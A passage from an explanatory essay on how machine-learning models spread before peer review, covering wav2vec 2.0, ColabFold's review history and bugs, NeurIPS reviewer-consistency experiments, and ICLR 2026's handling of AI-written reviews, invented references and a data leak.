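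The audio library of PyTorch, the software on which fairseq runs, also offers the weights. PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.pipelines._wav2vec2.impl* credits the original authors and redistributes the weights under the same licence. It includes a small model fine-tuned on ten minutes of speech, which users can try. By then, users could get wav2vec 2.0 from at least three places, only one of which was the developers' own.

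### How did it spread to other languages?

The first models were pre-trained only on English audiobooks. To use them for another language, people would have had to hope that what the models had learned about English sounds would carry over, or repeat the expensive pre-training with recordings in that language.

Facebook AI's September post already described a way around this, called XLSR. The developers pre-trained one model on untranscribed speech in 12 languages, so that it could use what it learned from languages with more recordings to process those with few. It made far fewer errors on the languages with little data than models trained on a single language. The tests measured phoneme errors, so the results aren't comparable with the word error rates for English.

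The developers also looked at which speech units the model used for each language. Some units were used for only one language and others for several. English and German used similar units, as did Basque and Catalan. The post presented this as a sign that related languages share units. English and German are related, but Basque isn't related to Catalan or to any other known living language. Basque and Catalan are spoken near each other, and many Basque speakers also speak Spanish, so similar pronunciation may be a better explanation than common ancestry.

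A larger version, XLSR-53, covered 53 languages but could not transcribe any of them until someone fine-tuned it. In March 2021, Hugging Face organised a community week in which volunteers fine-tuned it for many languages and shared the resulting models. If a volunteer had fine-tuned a model for Turkish, for example, the next person who needed one could download it. Facebook released its own fine-tuned multilingual version that October.

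Later models reduced the remaining work in different ways:

- wav2vec-U, whose code Facebook released in May 2021, learns to recognise speech without any transcribed recordings.
- XLS-R, also from 2021, extended the multilingual pre-training to a larger scale.
- MMS keeps many languages in one model. The user chooses a language in the settings, and the model uses a small set of additional weights for it.
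- Wav2Vec2-BERT 2.0 learned from 4.5 million hours of audio, about 85 times as much as the largest original model.

Hugging Face now recommends Wav2Vec2-BERT 2.0, a later model in the same family, for fine-tuning. The original wav2vec 2.0 is still available.

### What do download counts measure?

Hugging Face shows a download count for each model, and people often treat these counts as a measure of use.

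A model can consist of several files. Hugging Face's *wav2vec2-large-xlsr-53* page, for instance, has two copies of the XLSR-53 weights for use with different software, each 1.27 gigabytes, and a settings file of less than two kilobytes. Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for particular files, usually the settings file, so that one person downloading a model isn't counted several times.

Hugging Face's download figures measure requests from computers rather than the number of people using a model. A program that fetches the model every night for an automatic test adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that uses it to transcribe calls from a million customers might download it only once. The figure for wav2vec 2.0 also leaves out everyone who got the weights from Facebook or PyTorch, including all the earliest users, since the model wasn't on Hugging Face in 2020. It doesn't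 include the volunteers' fine-tuned versions either, because those are counted separately.

The counts are more useful for comparing models on the same site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed 851,000 models on Hugging Face with 2.2 billion downloads between them, an average of about 2,600 each. Few models are likely to be near that average. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, had reached roughly 4,000 times that figure by September 2025. Putting a model online lets other people use it, but most models reach only a small audience, and a great many must have hardly any downloads.

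## What did peer review change in ColabFold, which was in use before it was published?

ColabFold is a free tool for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers created the code repository on 19 July 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, almost four weeks before they posted a preprint. The journal *Nature Methods* published the paper at the end of May 2022.

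The journal also published the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, which show what peer review changed. The paper gained more realistic timings, better comparisons and shared data. The software changed much less, and its developers were still fixing bugs after publication.

### How does ColabFold predict a protein's shape?

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids fairly cheaply, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold2, a model from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. In CASP14, an international test of such predictions, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

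*Nature* published the AlphaFold2 paper in July 2021, and DeepMind released the code and weights that month. The model inside ColabFold had therefore already passed peer review, but the parts the ColabFold team built around it had not.

AlphaFold2 works from an alignment, a table with the protein's sequence in the top row and those of related proteins below it, lined up so that matching positions share a column. If two columns tend to change together from one protein to the next, those two positions probably touch in the folded protein. In *ColabFold*, a set of lecture slides, the tool's lead developer, Mirdita (2021), told students that AlphaFold2's prediction is only as good as this table.

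Finding the related proteins can take hours for a single protein and requires more than two terabytes of databases, according to the published *ColabFold* paper (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022). Users also need a graphics processor with plenty of memory to run the model.

ColabFold replaces AlphaFold2's search with a faster program called MMseqs2. The user opens a notebook in Google Colab, pastes in a sequence and runs it:

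1. The notebook sends the sequence to a server that the ColabFold team provides.
2. MMseqs2 compares it with 29.3 million representative sequences, each standing for a cluster of similar ones, instead of with all 277.5 million in the database. It looks inside a cluster only if the representative matches, which makes this search about ten times faster.
3. The server uses the results to search a second database, which contains proteins from environmental samples.
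4. A filter removes near-duplicates but keeps a mixture of close and distant relatives. About 30 sufficiently varied sequences are often enough for a good prediction.
5. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape on one of Google's processors, and the notebook displays it with estimates of how far to trust each part.

ColabFold's search is 40 to 60 times faster than AlphaFold2's. A single prediction is only about five times faster from start to finish, because the AlphaFold2 model still takes time to run.

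ColabFold could also predict complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together. DeepMind's first release wasn't designed for them, but people soon shared workarounds on Twitter. Yoshitaka Moriwaki of the University of Tokyo posted that AlphaFold2 could model two proteins if the user joined their sequences with a long linker. Shortly afterwards, Minkyung Baek found that the linker was unnecessary. AlphaFold2 numbers the amino acids along a chain and treats all pairs whose numbers differ by 32 or more as equally far apart. If the numbering jumps by 200 between the two proteins, the model handles them as separate chains. The ColabFold team built this trick into the notebooks.

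### How much did people use it before publication?

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2021 | The developers create the code repository |
| 15 August | They post the first preprint on bioRxiv |
| 29 October | They post a second version, and *Nature Methods* receives the manuscript |
| 11 November | They add AlphaFold-Multimer, DeepMind's new model for complexes |
| 8 February 2022 | They post a third version of the preprint |
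| 1 March | The journal agrees in principle to publish |
| 11 April | The journal accepts the paper |
| 30 May | The journal publishes it online |

The preprint had been public for almost eight months when the journal accepted the paper. During that time, the team grew from three authors on the first version to six, including Moriwaki, on the third (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues' *ColabFold*).

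The best figure for early use comes from Mirdita's slides for a 2021 lecture. By then, ColabFold had predicted over 400,000 structures for researchers around the world, all before the paper was accepted. No source gives a comparable total for later years, so the share of ColabFold's use that came before review is unknown.

Researchers were also relying on ColabFold in their own papers. One team used its predictions to help determine the structure of the human nuclear pore complex, a huge assembly of proteins that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus. That team posted its preprint in October 2021, the same month the ColabFold team submitted its manuscript.

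*Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins*, published in a journal on 30 November, guided readers through the ColabFold notebooks while ColabFold's own paper was still under review. It explained which notebook suited beginners and warned that the notebooks changed often. By 4 March 2022, BCRF's *AlphaFold code* (2022), a help page from a computing facility at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told biochemists that they only had to paste in a sequence and click through the steps.

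The speedup the developers claimed for ColabFold's search grew over the same period. The first preprint, Mirdita, Ovchinnikov and Steinegger (2021), *ColabFold*, described the search as about 16 times faster than AlphaFold2's. Mirdita's slides gave 20 to 30 times, and the published paper 40 to 60 times. The reviewers hadn't asked for a higher figure. The team kept working on the search during those months, which probably explains at least part of the increase, though the tests may also have differed.

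### What did the reviewers object to?

The two anonymous reviewers whose reports appear in Nature Methods' *Peer Review Information* both liked ColabFold. Reviewer 2 called it "a fantastic publicly available resource" and praised the way people had worked out in public how to predict protein complexes. Reviewer 1 saw little new science in it but thought it made an important contribution by letting people with few technical skills run AlphaFold2.

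Reviewer 1's sharpest criticism concerned the timings. The team had predicted the structures of 1,762 proteins from *Methanocaldococcus jannaschii*, a single-celled microbe, and said this took 40 hours on one graphics processor, or about 1.4 minutes per protein. But the 40 hours left out the search for related sequences, which took another hour on a machine with 128 processor cores and two terabytes of memory. The reviewer, who had no machine that powerful even on a multi-million-dollar computing cluster, called the claim "a ridiculous overselling of results" and asked how long a real user would have to wait.

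The authors agreed with Reviewer 1 that the search machine was unrealistically large. They repeated the search on one with 24 cores and a quarter of the memory, and the time rose from 58 minutes to 113. They also reported that the prediction step took 46 hours on a different graphics processor. The total rose from about 41 hours to 48, but the search accounted for less than one of the extra hours, so the oversized machine had made little difference to the total.

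The new figures still didn't show how long a real user would wait. The authors explained that they had tested a version for people's own computers. Someone could repeat the test in Google Colab only if Google happened to assign a fast enough processor and the user already had the alignments. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, an article on using the model in undergraduate biochemistry, reports that ColabFold typically took between 30 minutes and an hour per prediction on Google's free machines. The published test works out at 1.6 minutes per protein. The two aren't directly comparable, because the proteins and settings differed, and the proteins in the published test were fairly short, averaging 268 amino acids. But a student using the free notebook should expect a much longer wait than the published figure suggests.

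The abstract's figure of "close to 1,000 structures per day" also remained slightly overstated after peer review, since 1,762 proteins in 48 hours is 881 per day.

Both reviewers noticed that the manuscript introduced ColabFold as a way to run two models, AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold, but barely tested RoseTTAFold, which comes from another research group and uses many of the same ideas as AlphaFold2. The authors added RoseTTAFold to their comparison on the CASP14 proteins. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 being a perfect match.

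| Method | Hardest proteins | All proteins |
|---|---|---|
| ColabFold running AlphaFold2 | 0.826 | 0.887 |
| AlphaFold2 with its own search | 0.790 | 0.888 |
| DeepMind's own Colab notebook | 0.744 | not given |
| ColabFold running RoseTTAFold | 0.620 | 0.754 |

RoseTTAFold did clearly worse, as Reviewer 2 had expected. This was useful to anyone choosing between the two notebooks, and readers of the submitted manuscript could easily have thought the models were equally accurate.

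ColabFold also appears to beat AlphaFold2 on the hardest proteins, but its developers had used those same proteins to tune their search, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. The published paper discloses this, and neither reviewer commented on it. Across all the proteins, the two methods perform equally well. Kallenborn, Chacon and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2*, tested both again on 20 of the hardest CASP14 proteins and found similar accuracy. That team included two of ColabFold's developers. The safest conclusion is that ColabFold matches AlphaFold2 in accuracy and that its advantage is speed.

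Reviewer 1 was puzzled by a few proteins on which ColabFold did far better than AlphaFold2, and asked to see the alignments. The authors uploaded all the alignments and predictions from their tests and added a table of the proteins on which the methods differed most. Other researchers could then investigate the differences.

Reviewer 2 asked whether difficult proteins would benefit from extra "recycles", in which the model tries to improve its own prediction. The authors increased the number from 3 to 12, and the average TM-score rose from 0.887 to 0.898. Predictions for proteins with few known relatives improved the most. Users could apply this straight away, because the notebook lets them choose the number of recycles.

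Reviewer 1 also objected to the phrase "accessible to all" in the paper's title. At the time, DeepMind allowed only non-commercial use of AlphaFold2's weights, so companies couldn't legally use the main part of the tool. The reviewer wanted the authors to say this in the paper and the notebook, and they added a clearer explanation of the licence to every notebook.

In the second round, each reviewer wrote only a sentence or two, and neither had any significant concerns left.

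### Which changes came from DeepMind?

Some of the differences between the submitted and published versions of the ColabFold paper arose because DeepMind changed its products during review.

DeepMind had described AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold2 trained for complexes, in a preprint in October 2021. It released the code and weights after the ColabFold team submitted its manuscript. The team added the new model on 11 November, 13 days after the submission.

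Reviewer 2 wrote that AlphaFold-Multimer had superseded ColabFold's approach to complexes, and assumed that the authors would include it. They would probably have done so anyway. The reviewer's more important request was for a comparison with an outside method, because the manuscript had compared ColabFold's predictions of complexes only with each other. The authors then tested 17 complexes. AlphaFold-Multimer was the most accurate overall, but ColabFold's older numbering trick did better on some of them, which was a reason to keep both.

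DeepMind also dropped the ban on commercial use, and the ColabFold team then removed the same restriction from its own databases. The team told Reviewer 1 that everyone could now use the tool, and kept the paper's title. DeepMind's change resolved the objection, which had been correct when the reviewer made it.

| Change | What the reviewers did | What DeepMind did |
|---|---|---|
| Search timed on a smaller machine | Asked for realistic timings | Nothing |
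| RoseTTAFold added to the comparison | Asked for it | Nothing |
| Alignments and predictions shared | Asked for the alignments | Nothing |
| Clearer licence notices | Asked for them | Nothing |
| Commercial use allowed | Pointed out the restriction | Removed it |
| AlphaFold-Multimer added | Expected it | Released the model |
| Complexes compared with another method | Asked for it | Released the model used in the comparison |

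Later users have mostly accepted the claim in the ColabFold paper's title. *Utilizing an artificial intelligence system to build the digital structural proteome*, a November 2022 study that used ColabFold to predict the structures of proteins from reef-building corals, called the claim "seemingly not an exaggeration".

### What did review not catch?

On 10 October 2022, more than four months after publication, the developers announced in ColabFold's log that they had fixed a bug in the prediction of complexes. The program had not been using the random seed.

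With AlphaFold-Multimer, ColabFold returned the same structure whatever random seed the user entered. The seed is a number that determines the random choices AlphaFold2 makes, such as which related sequences to use when there are too many to fit. A different seed may give a different shape, so researchers try several to look for alternative shapes or to see whether a prediction is stable.

This wouldn't have made any single prediction wrong, but a researcher who tried five seeds and got five identical structures could have thought the prediction was very reliable, when in effect the program had made the same prediction five times.

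The log doesn't record when the bug began. It may have arrived with AlphaFold-Multimer in November 2021. In the notes for that release, DeepMind warned programmers that they now had to supply a seed whenever they called the prediction function (a copy of the notes is hosted on Galaxy, a free platform for running scientific software). If the ColabFold team made a mistake in adapting to this change, the bug was there for eleven months, including most of the review. A reviewer could have found it by predicting one complex with two different seeds, but neither report mentions such a test.

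In February 2023, the developers fixed another problem with seeds. An option meant to produce more varied predictions had not been changing the seed between recycles, according to a later copy of ColabFold's log.

The published paper also contains an error introduced during review. Reviewer 2 asked for more of the *M. jannaschii* results in the main text, so the authors added the average confidence scores of AlphaFold2 and ColabFold, 89.75 and 88.78, and wrote that they came from a sample of 50 proteins. The methods section gives almost exactly these figures as the averages for the whole set, and gives 90.68 and 89.33 for the sample. ColabFold is about one point behind either way, so the conclusion stands. However, these scores are the model's own estimates of its accuracy, so they can't show by themselves that a faster setting is just as accurate.

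The developers had fixed several other faults before the journal accepted the paper:

- On 20 August 2021, they warned that some large alignments had become worse. They had limited each alignment to its 1,000 most varied sequences to stop Google Colab from crashing, and this had removed too many close relatives of the user's protein. They fixed the problem the next day and advised people who had used the tool since 16 August to run their proteins again.
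- From 11 to 14 November, an option to predict a shape without an alignment used an alignment anyway.
- From 11 to 20 November, an option to tidy up the predicted shape by simulating physical forces returned the untidied shape. The developers credited the repair to Kevin Pan, who is not one of the paper's authors.

The first of these faults began the day after the team posted the preprint. The reviewers assessed a method that included the repair, since the published filter keeps up to 3,000 sequences from each of five groups, ranging from distant relatives to close ones.

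The developers fixed all three faults within days, faster than a journal could have arranged a review. But anyone who had already downloaded an affected prediction would have had to read the log to find out. A later reader would need the prediction's date or the software version to tell whether one of these faults had affected it.

### What happens when the shared server fails?

ColabFold is still in wide use. By October 2024, 1,943 people had bookmarked its code repository on GitHub, and users had made 491 copies that they could modify. *Foldy*, a 2024 paper about a rival tool, named ColabFold and DeepMind's notebook as the most successful projects for making AlphaFold available to more people. The developers have since added notebooks for newer models, and the software can prepare alignments for AlphaFold 3.

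Other programs also use ColabFold's MMseqs2 server. The prediction service in Phenix, a package for working out molecular structures from laboratory data, uses it along with scripts derived from ColabFold. A fault on the server can therefore stop predictions for people who have never opened a ColabFold notebook.

Faulty hardware interrupted the server on 26 December 2022 and again on 3 January 2023. In July 2023, the team had to use a backup server with older databases for about four days. The notebooks kept working, but a researcher who repeated a prediction during that time could have got a different alignment, and so a different structure, without changing anything.

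When the server stalled in December 2025, Arthur Kaser (2025) of the University of Cambridge reported on a mailing list that a newer model, Boltz-2, had stopped working in ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules. Tom Goddard, one of ChimeraX's developers, replied that there was "no substitute for that server" and said it had two terabytes of memory and probably 128 cores. Reviewer 1 had complained about a machine of this size. Ordinary users can do without their own only because the ColabFold team gives them free access to one.

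A failed search can also make later predictions worse without stopping the program. *OpenFold prediction* (Goddard, July 2026) describes a case in which the ColabFold search returned an error and no alignment. ChimeraX saved the empty alignment and used it the next time someone predicted the same protein. The developers of ChimeraX have since fixed this bug in their program, but before then a user could have received a poor prediction without knowing that it was made without any related sequences.

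The shared server has limits even when it works. The developers restrict the number of requests and ask people not to use it for large projects. They also point out in ColabFold's wiki that some users may not be allowed to send their sequences to an outside server, as might be the case for a company developing a drug.

People with enough equipment can run the search themselves. On Goddard's machine, which had 64 gigabytes of memory and a good graphics processor, searches took about 30 seconds each in a batch of 500. A search run alone took about five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 seconds on the ColabFold server. The version of MMseqs2 that Kallenborn and colleagues wrote for graphics processors needs about a seventh of the memory, which makes a private copy more practical. In August 2024, Galaxy's *ColabFold* announced a version that runs entirely on Galaxy's own computers, with a limit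 of 20 sequences per file.

The lab of Martin Steinegger, one of ColabFold's original authors, now offers *AlphaFold2 WebGPU*, a version of AlphaFold2 that runs in a web browser on the user's own graphics processor. But it still sends the sequence to the public ColabFold server unless the user supplies an alignment or chooses to do without one.

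## What does peer review add once a result is already in use?

Peer review improved the ColabFold paper's tests and explanations more than it improved the tool. People who use other early releases can expect similar help, since reviewers may find a mistake, ask for a fairer comparison or get the authors to explain a limitation. They learn less from a conference's decision to accept or reject the paper, because reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and both times each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

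### How often do two committees agree?

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment while in charge of choosing papers for NeurIPS. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two groups and had each group judge these papers separately. Four papers dropped out, and the groups disagreed about 43 of the remaining 166, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

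*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They assigned each paper to two committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair, without telling either about the other. If only one committee wanted a paper, NeurIPS accepted it unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix.

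In the table, A stands for the committees that judged the original copies and B for those that judged the duplicates.

| | B accepted | B did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 99 | 107 |
| **A did not accept** | 96 | 580 |

Both committees accepted 99 papers. Committee A accepted another 107 that B rejected, which was 52% of A's 206 acceptances. Committee B accepted another 96 that A rejected, which was 49% of B's 195. If NeurIPS had repeated its review with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

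The committees disagreed about 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. This is much lower than half because both committees rejected so many of the same papers.

Two committees choosing papers at random, at the same acceptance rate as the real ones, would have disagreed on 35% of the papers, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees agreed clearly more often than that.

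| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers the committees disagreed about | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from drawing lots | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Papers turned down that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the rest, almost the same share as in 2014. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, so this growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions much less consistent. The 2014 sample was small, though, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest change.

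### Why did the committees disagree?

Many of the papers were close calls. After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews, and received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. Respondents said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

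Reviewers also differ in what they value. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score from 2014 as a sum of three parts:

score = the quality reviewers agree on + how generous this reviewer usually is + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

They estimated the variation in each part at 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for individual opinion. NeurIPS can correct for generosity by comparing the scores a reviewer gives to different papers. Individual opinion makes up about half of the remaining variation, or 1.27 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27).

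Such an opinion may still be right, because the reviewer may know something the others don't. Authors have trouble ranking papers too. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, people who had co-written several papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

The most serious disagreements arose when one committee found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS rejected four papers for fatal flaws even though one committee had accepted them. These cases show that review can catch errors that matter to anyone relying on a result. But papers normally have only one committee, and the outcome for these four would then have depended on who reviewed them. The experiment also couldn't count flaws that both committees missed.

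Being more selective would probably not make the decisions more reliable. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or for a special mention called a spotlight. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees picked 29 papers for these honours and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. These choices are more subjective than ordinary acceptances because they depend partly on what might interest a broad audience. Still, a user shouldn't read much into the difference between a spotlight paper and any other accepted paper.

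### Do reviewers' scores predict which papers become influential?

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers and calculated the correlation between citations and the reviewers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no such relationship.

| Papers | What reviewers rated | Correlation with citations |
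|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted papers | Overall quality | 0.05 |
| The same papers | Whether the paper might have a major impact | 0.16 |
| The same papers | The reviewer's confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected papers | Overall quality | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score barely predicted citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted them better, even though it wasn't a rating of the paper's merits. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also find easier to understand and cite.

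They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Their figures support the claim about good papers better than the claim about poor ones. Among rejected papers, the correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means that scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citations. They measured citations on a scale that stops a few hugely cited papers from dominating the result.

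The near-zero result for accepted papers may also make reviewers look worse than they are. Most of these papers had high scores, and a relationship is harder to find when scores differ little. Similarly, a basketball coach who picks only very tall players may find that height doesn't predict who gets the most points, even if it matters a great deal in the general population.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. A company may run a model every day without citing the paper, and a researcher may cite a method only to say that a new one beats it. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations don't measure adoption in industry.

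### What happens to rejected papers?

NeurIPS rejected 1,264 papers in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence searched for papers with similar titles and the same contact author, and found 680:

- 427 had appeared at another conference or in a journal. The most common were AAAI, with 72 papers, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, with 57. Another 15 were accepted by NeurIPS itself in a later year.
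- 177 were only on arXiv.
- 76 were online somewhere else, with no sign of formal publication.

The other 584 may have remained unpublished, or their authors may have changed the titles too much for the search to find them.

Some of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later collected hundreds or thousands of citations. The most cited of them had more citations than all but two of the papers accepted that year. Its authors may have improved it after the rejection, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers misjudged the version they saw. But a user who ignored every rejected paper would have missed one of the most influential papers submitted.

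In an older example, two conferences rejected SIFT, an image-recognition method, in the 1990s. Neither case shows how often reviewers reject valuable work.

### Can review keep up with the number of papers?

Conferences now have to find reviewers for far more papers than when NeurIPS ran its experiments.

| Year | Submissions to NeurIPS | Submissions to ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,678 | |
| 2020 | 9,467 | |
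| 2024 | 15,671 | 7,262 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 11,603 |
| 2026 | 30,709 | 19,525 |

Most of the growth in NeurIPS submissions is recent. The conference received only 10,411 in 2022, according to Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. The 2026 figure is 42% higher than the year before and comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper about redesigning peer review.

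ICLR's reviewers received about 40,500 papers for the 2027 conference, more than twice as many as the year before, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). If the number had kept growing as it did from 2023 to 2026, it would have reached about 28,900. Many people blame AI writing tools for the jump, but this explanation can't be tested with the paper's data.

At first, the conferences recruited reviewers quickly enough to keep up with submissions, but they did not add area chairs as quickly. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), NeurIPS submissions rose by 38% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of reviewers rose by 50% and the number of area chairs by only 19%. At ICLR, submissions rose by 60%, the number of reviewers doubled, and the number of area chairs rose by 32%. Area chairs have to weigh conflicting reviews,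 so they are harder to replace with newcomers.

By 2026, the number of reviewers was growing more slowly than the number of submissions. ICLR listed 21,674 reviewers that year, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). That was 18% more than in 2025, while submissions rose 68%. These lists show how many people signed up, but not how much time they had or how well they knew the subject.

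The NeurIPS 2025 organisers wrote in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that rapid recruitment made it more likely that inexperienced people would handle a paper, which made decisions less consistent. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private.

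It is less clear how much decisions have suffered. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated this from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang worked out how much reviewers of the same paper tended to differ, then simulated two committees judging each paper. The committees disagreed on 20–25% of the papers, with no reliable upward trend, although submissions had grown 24-fold.

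The real rate is probably somewhat higher. When Huang compared the method with the 2021 experiment, it predicted 22% disagreement, but the real committees had disagreed on 27% of the papers that weren't withdrawn. One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores are from after reviewers discuss the paper, when their opinions have already moved closer together.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* is more pessimistic. It found that scores became less consistent between 2023 and 2025, and that each paper received less reviewing for 2027. Only a new experiment with two committees could directly measure the effect on decisions. The last such experiment, run when NeurIPS was less than a third of its present size, added about 10% to the conference's reviewing work.

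Conferences have started to limit submissions. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers and restricts authors who have never published at a major venue, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. The paper itself proposes that every submission name one of its authors to review other papers, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. ICLR already asks for a reviewer from each submission. The limits on newcomers could leave some papers without a review at a leading conference, but their authors can still release a model.

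### How did ICLR 2026 deal with AI-written reviews, invented references and a leak?

ICLR's review process produced 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people (ICLR, 2026). The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which was 27% of all submissions and 39% of those that received a decision. The two rates differ because authors had withdrawn more than 5,000 papers and the organisers had rejected others for breaking the rules.

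Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had substantially altered about 11% of the text in that year's ICLR reviews, according to Huang. For 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they submitted. The organisers didn't want to punish reviewers who had read the paper carefully and used AI only to improve the wording.

ICLR's organisers ran two AI-detection programs on every review. If both classified a review as entirely AI-written, the organisers alerted the area chair, who considered this when judging the review's quality. ICLR said it would stop using reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews. Having a person make the final judgement limits the harm from false alarms, but this safeguard depends on area chairs having time to read the reviews properly.

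Some authors had also submitted papers that cited nonexistent publications, a common mistake by AI models. ICLR used a program to look up each reference in several databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the suspicious references and the organisers checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, though authors could appeal.

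An invented reference is a good reason to distrust a paper, because it suggests that the authors didn't check their own text. But it doesn't show whether the paper's model works, and a paper with correct references can still have a badly designed experiment.

The leak was more disruptive. Halfway through the discussion period, someone exploited a security flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviews, to collect and publish the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR soon received reports of threats, harassment and attempts to make secret deals. Some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

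The flaw had been there for three weeks, since authors began replying to their reviews. ICLR therefore restored all scores to what they had been before the replies, stopped the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. It gave the new area chairs extra time to judge how the discussion would have ended. The organisers banned people in the ICLR community who had taken part in the misconduct, and they also rejected those people's papers.

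ICLR said that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, which is some reassurance that the new area chairs didn't decide at random. But an author whose reply had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost that increase, and had to hope the new area chair would find the reply equally convincing.

Conferences can also reject a paper for its authors' conduct as reviewers. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work. Anyone using the methods in those papers would have learned nothing about them from the rejections.

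### Does review fail to pick winners, or does it test something else?

The citation results can be read as a failure of peer review, since reviewers spend thousands of hours scoring papers and their scores don't predict which accepted papers will be influential. A common defence is that reviewers are supposed to check whether a paper is sound, and a sound paper may be of little use to anyone.

The defence is partly right, because the NeurIPS committees did find wrong proofs and faulty methods, which citation counts don't reliably reveal. In 2014, NeurIPS also asked reviewers about a paper's potential impact separately from its overall quality, because the organisers knew that a technically strong paper might lead to no further work and a flawed one might start a new line of research.

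But NeurIPS also tells reviewers to judge significance, including whether others are likely to use the ideas. Predicting usefulness is therefore part of their job, and the evidence suggests they aren't very good at it. They also miss some technical errors, as the disagreements between committees showed.

Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that reviewers could check papers only for technical correctness, as the journal *PLOS One* does, and leave readers to decide what is important. This would suit results that are already in use, since users can find out for themselves whether a model helps them but are less likely to notice an unfair comparison or a test that was too easy. Reviewers would still sometimes disagree about what counts as a serious flaw. In two cases in the 2021 experiment, one committee thought a flaw was fatal and the other didn't.

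Peer review can still add information about a model that is already in use. People had downloaded DeepSeek's language model R1 millions of times by the time *Nature* published the paper on it, but the referees still got DeepSeek to add details about the model's training data. Such details can help users judge whether a model did well on a test because it had seen similar questions before. Revising a paper doesn't change the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the revisions help only users who read the new version.

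For users, the written reviews are often more informative than the decision. One reviewer pointed out that wav2vec 2.0's ten-minute result relied on text from thousands of audiobooks, which is useful to know for anyone working on a language with few books. Someone who knew only that NeurIPS had accepted the paper would not have learned this.

Users can't always read a paper's reviews, especially if the paper was rejected. When NeurIPS rejects a paper, few authors let it release the reviews. Paper Copilot lists 201 public rejections for 2024, out of more than 11,000 submissions that NeurIPS didn't accept. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected or withdrawn papers, so someone who wants to use a model from a paper that ICLR rejected can look up the objections and decide whether they matter for the task.

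## Can running a model replace reviewing the paper?

Someone who can't read a paper's reviews may still be able to run the model, and could reasonably trust their own test more than a reviewer's opinion. A conference paper gets a handful of reviewers, who don't have to run the code. Thousands of people may try a popular model on many kinds of input its developers never thought of. They can post its failures online the same day, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat it.

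Running a model is a good way to find out whether it works for the person using it. A linguist who has fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 for Welsh can compare its transcripts with her own, and so judge better than any reviewer how well it will do in her project. But she learns much less from running it about whether its developers compared it fairly with other models, whether they trained it on the test data, why it works, or how often it makes mistakes she doesn't notice.

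### Do users find failures quickly?

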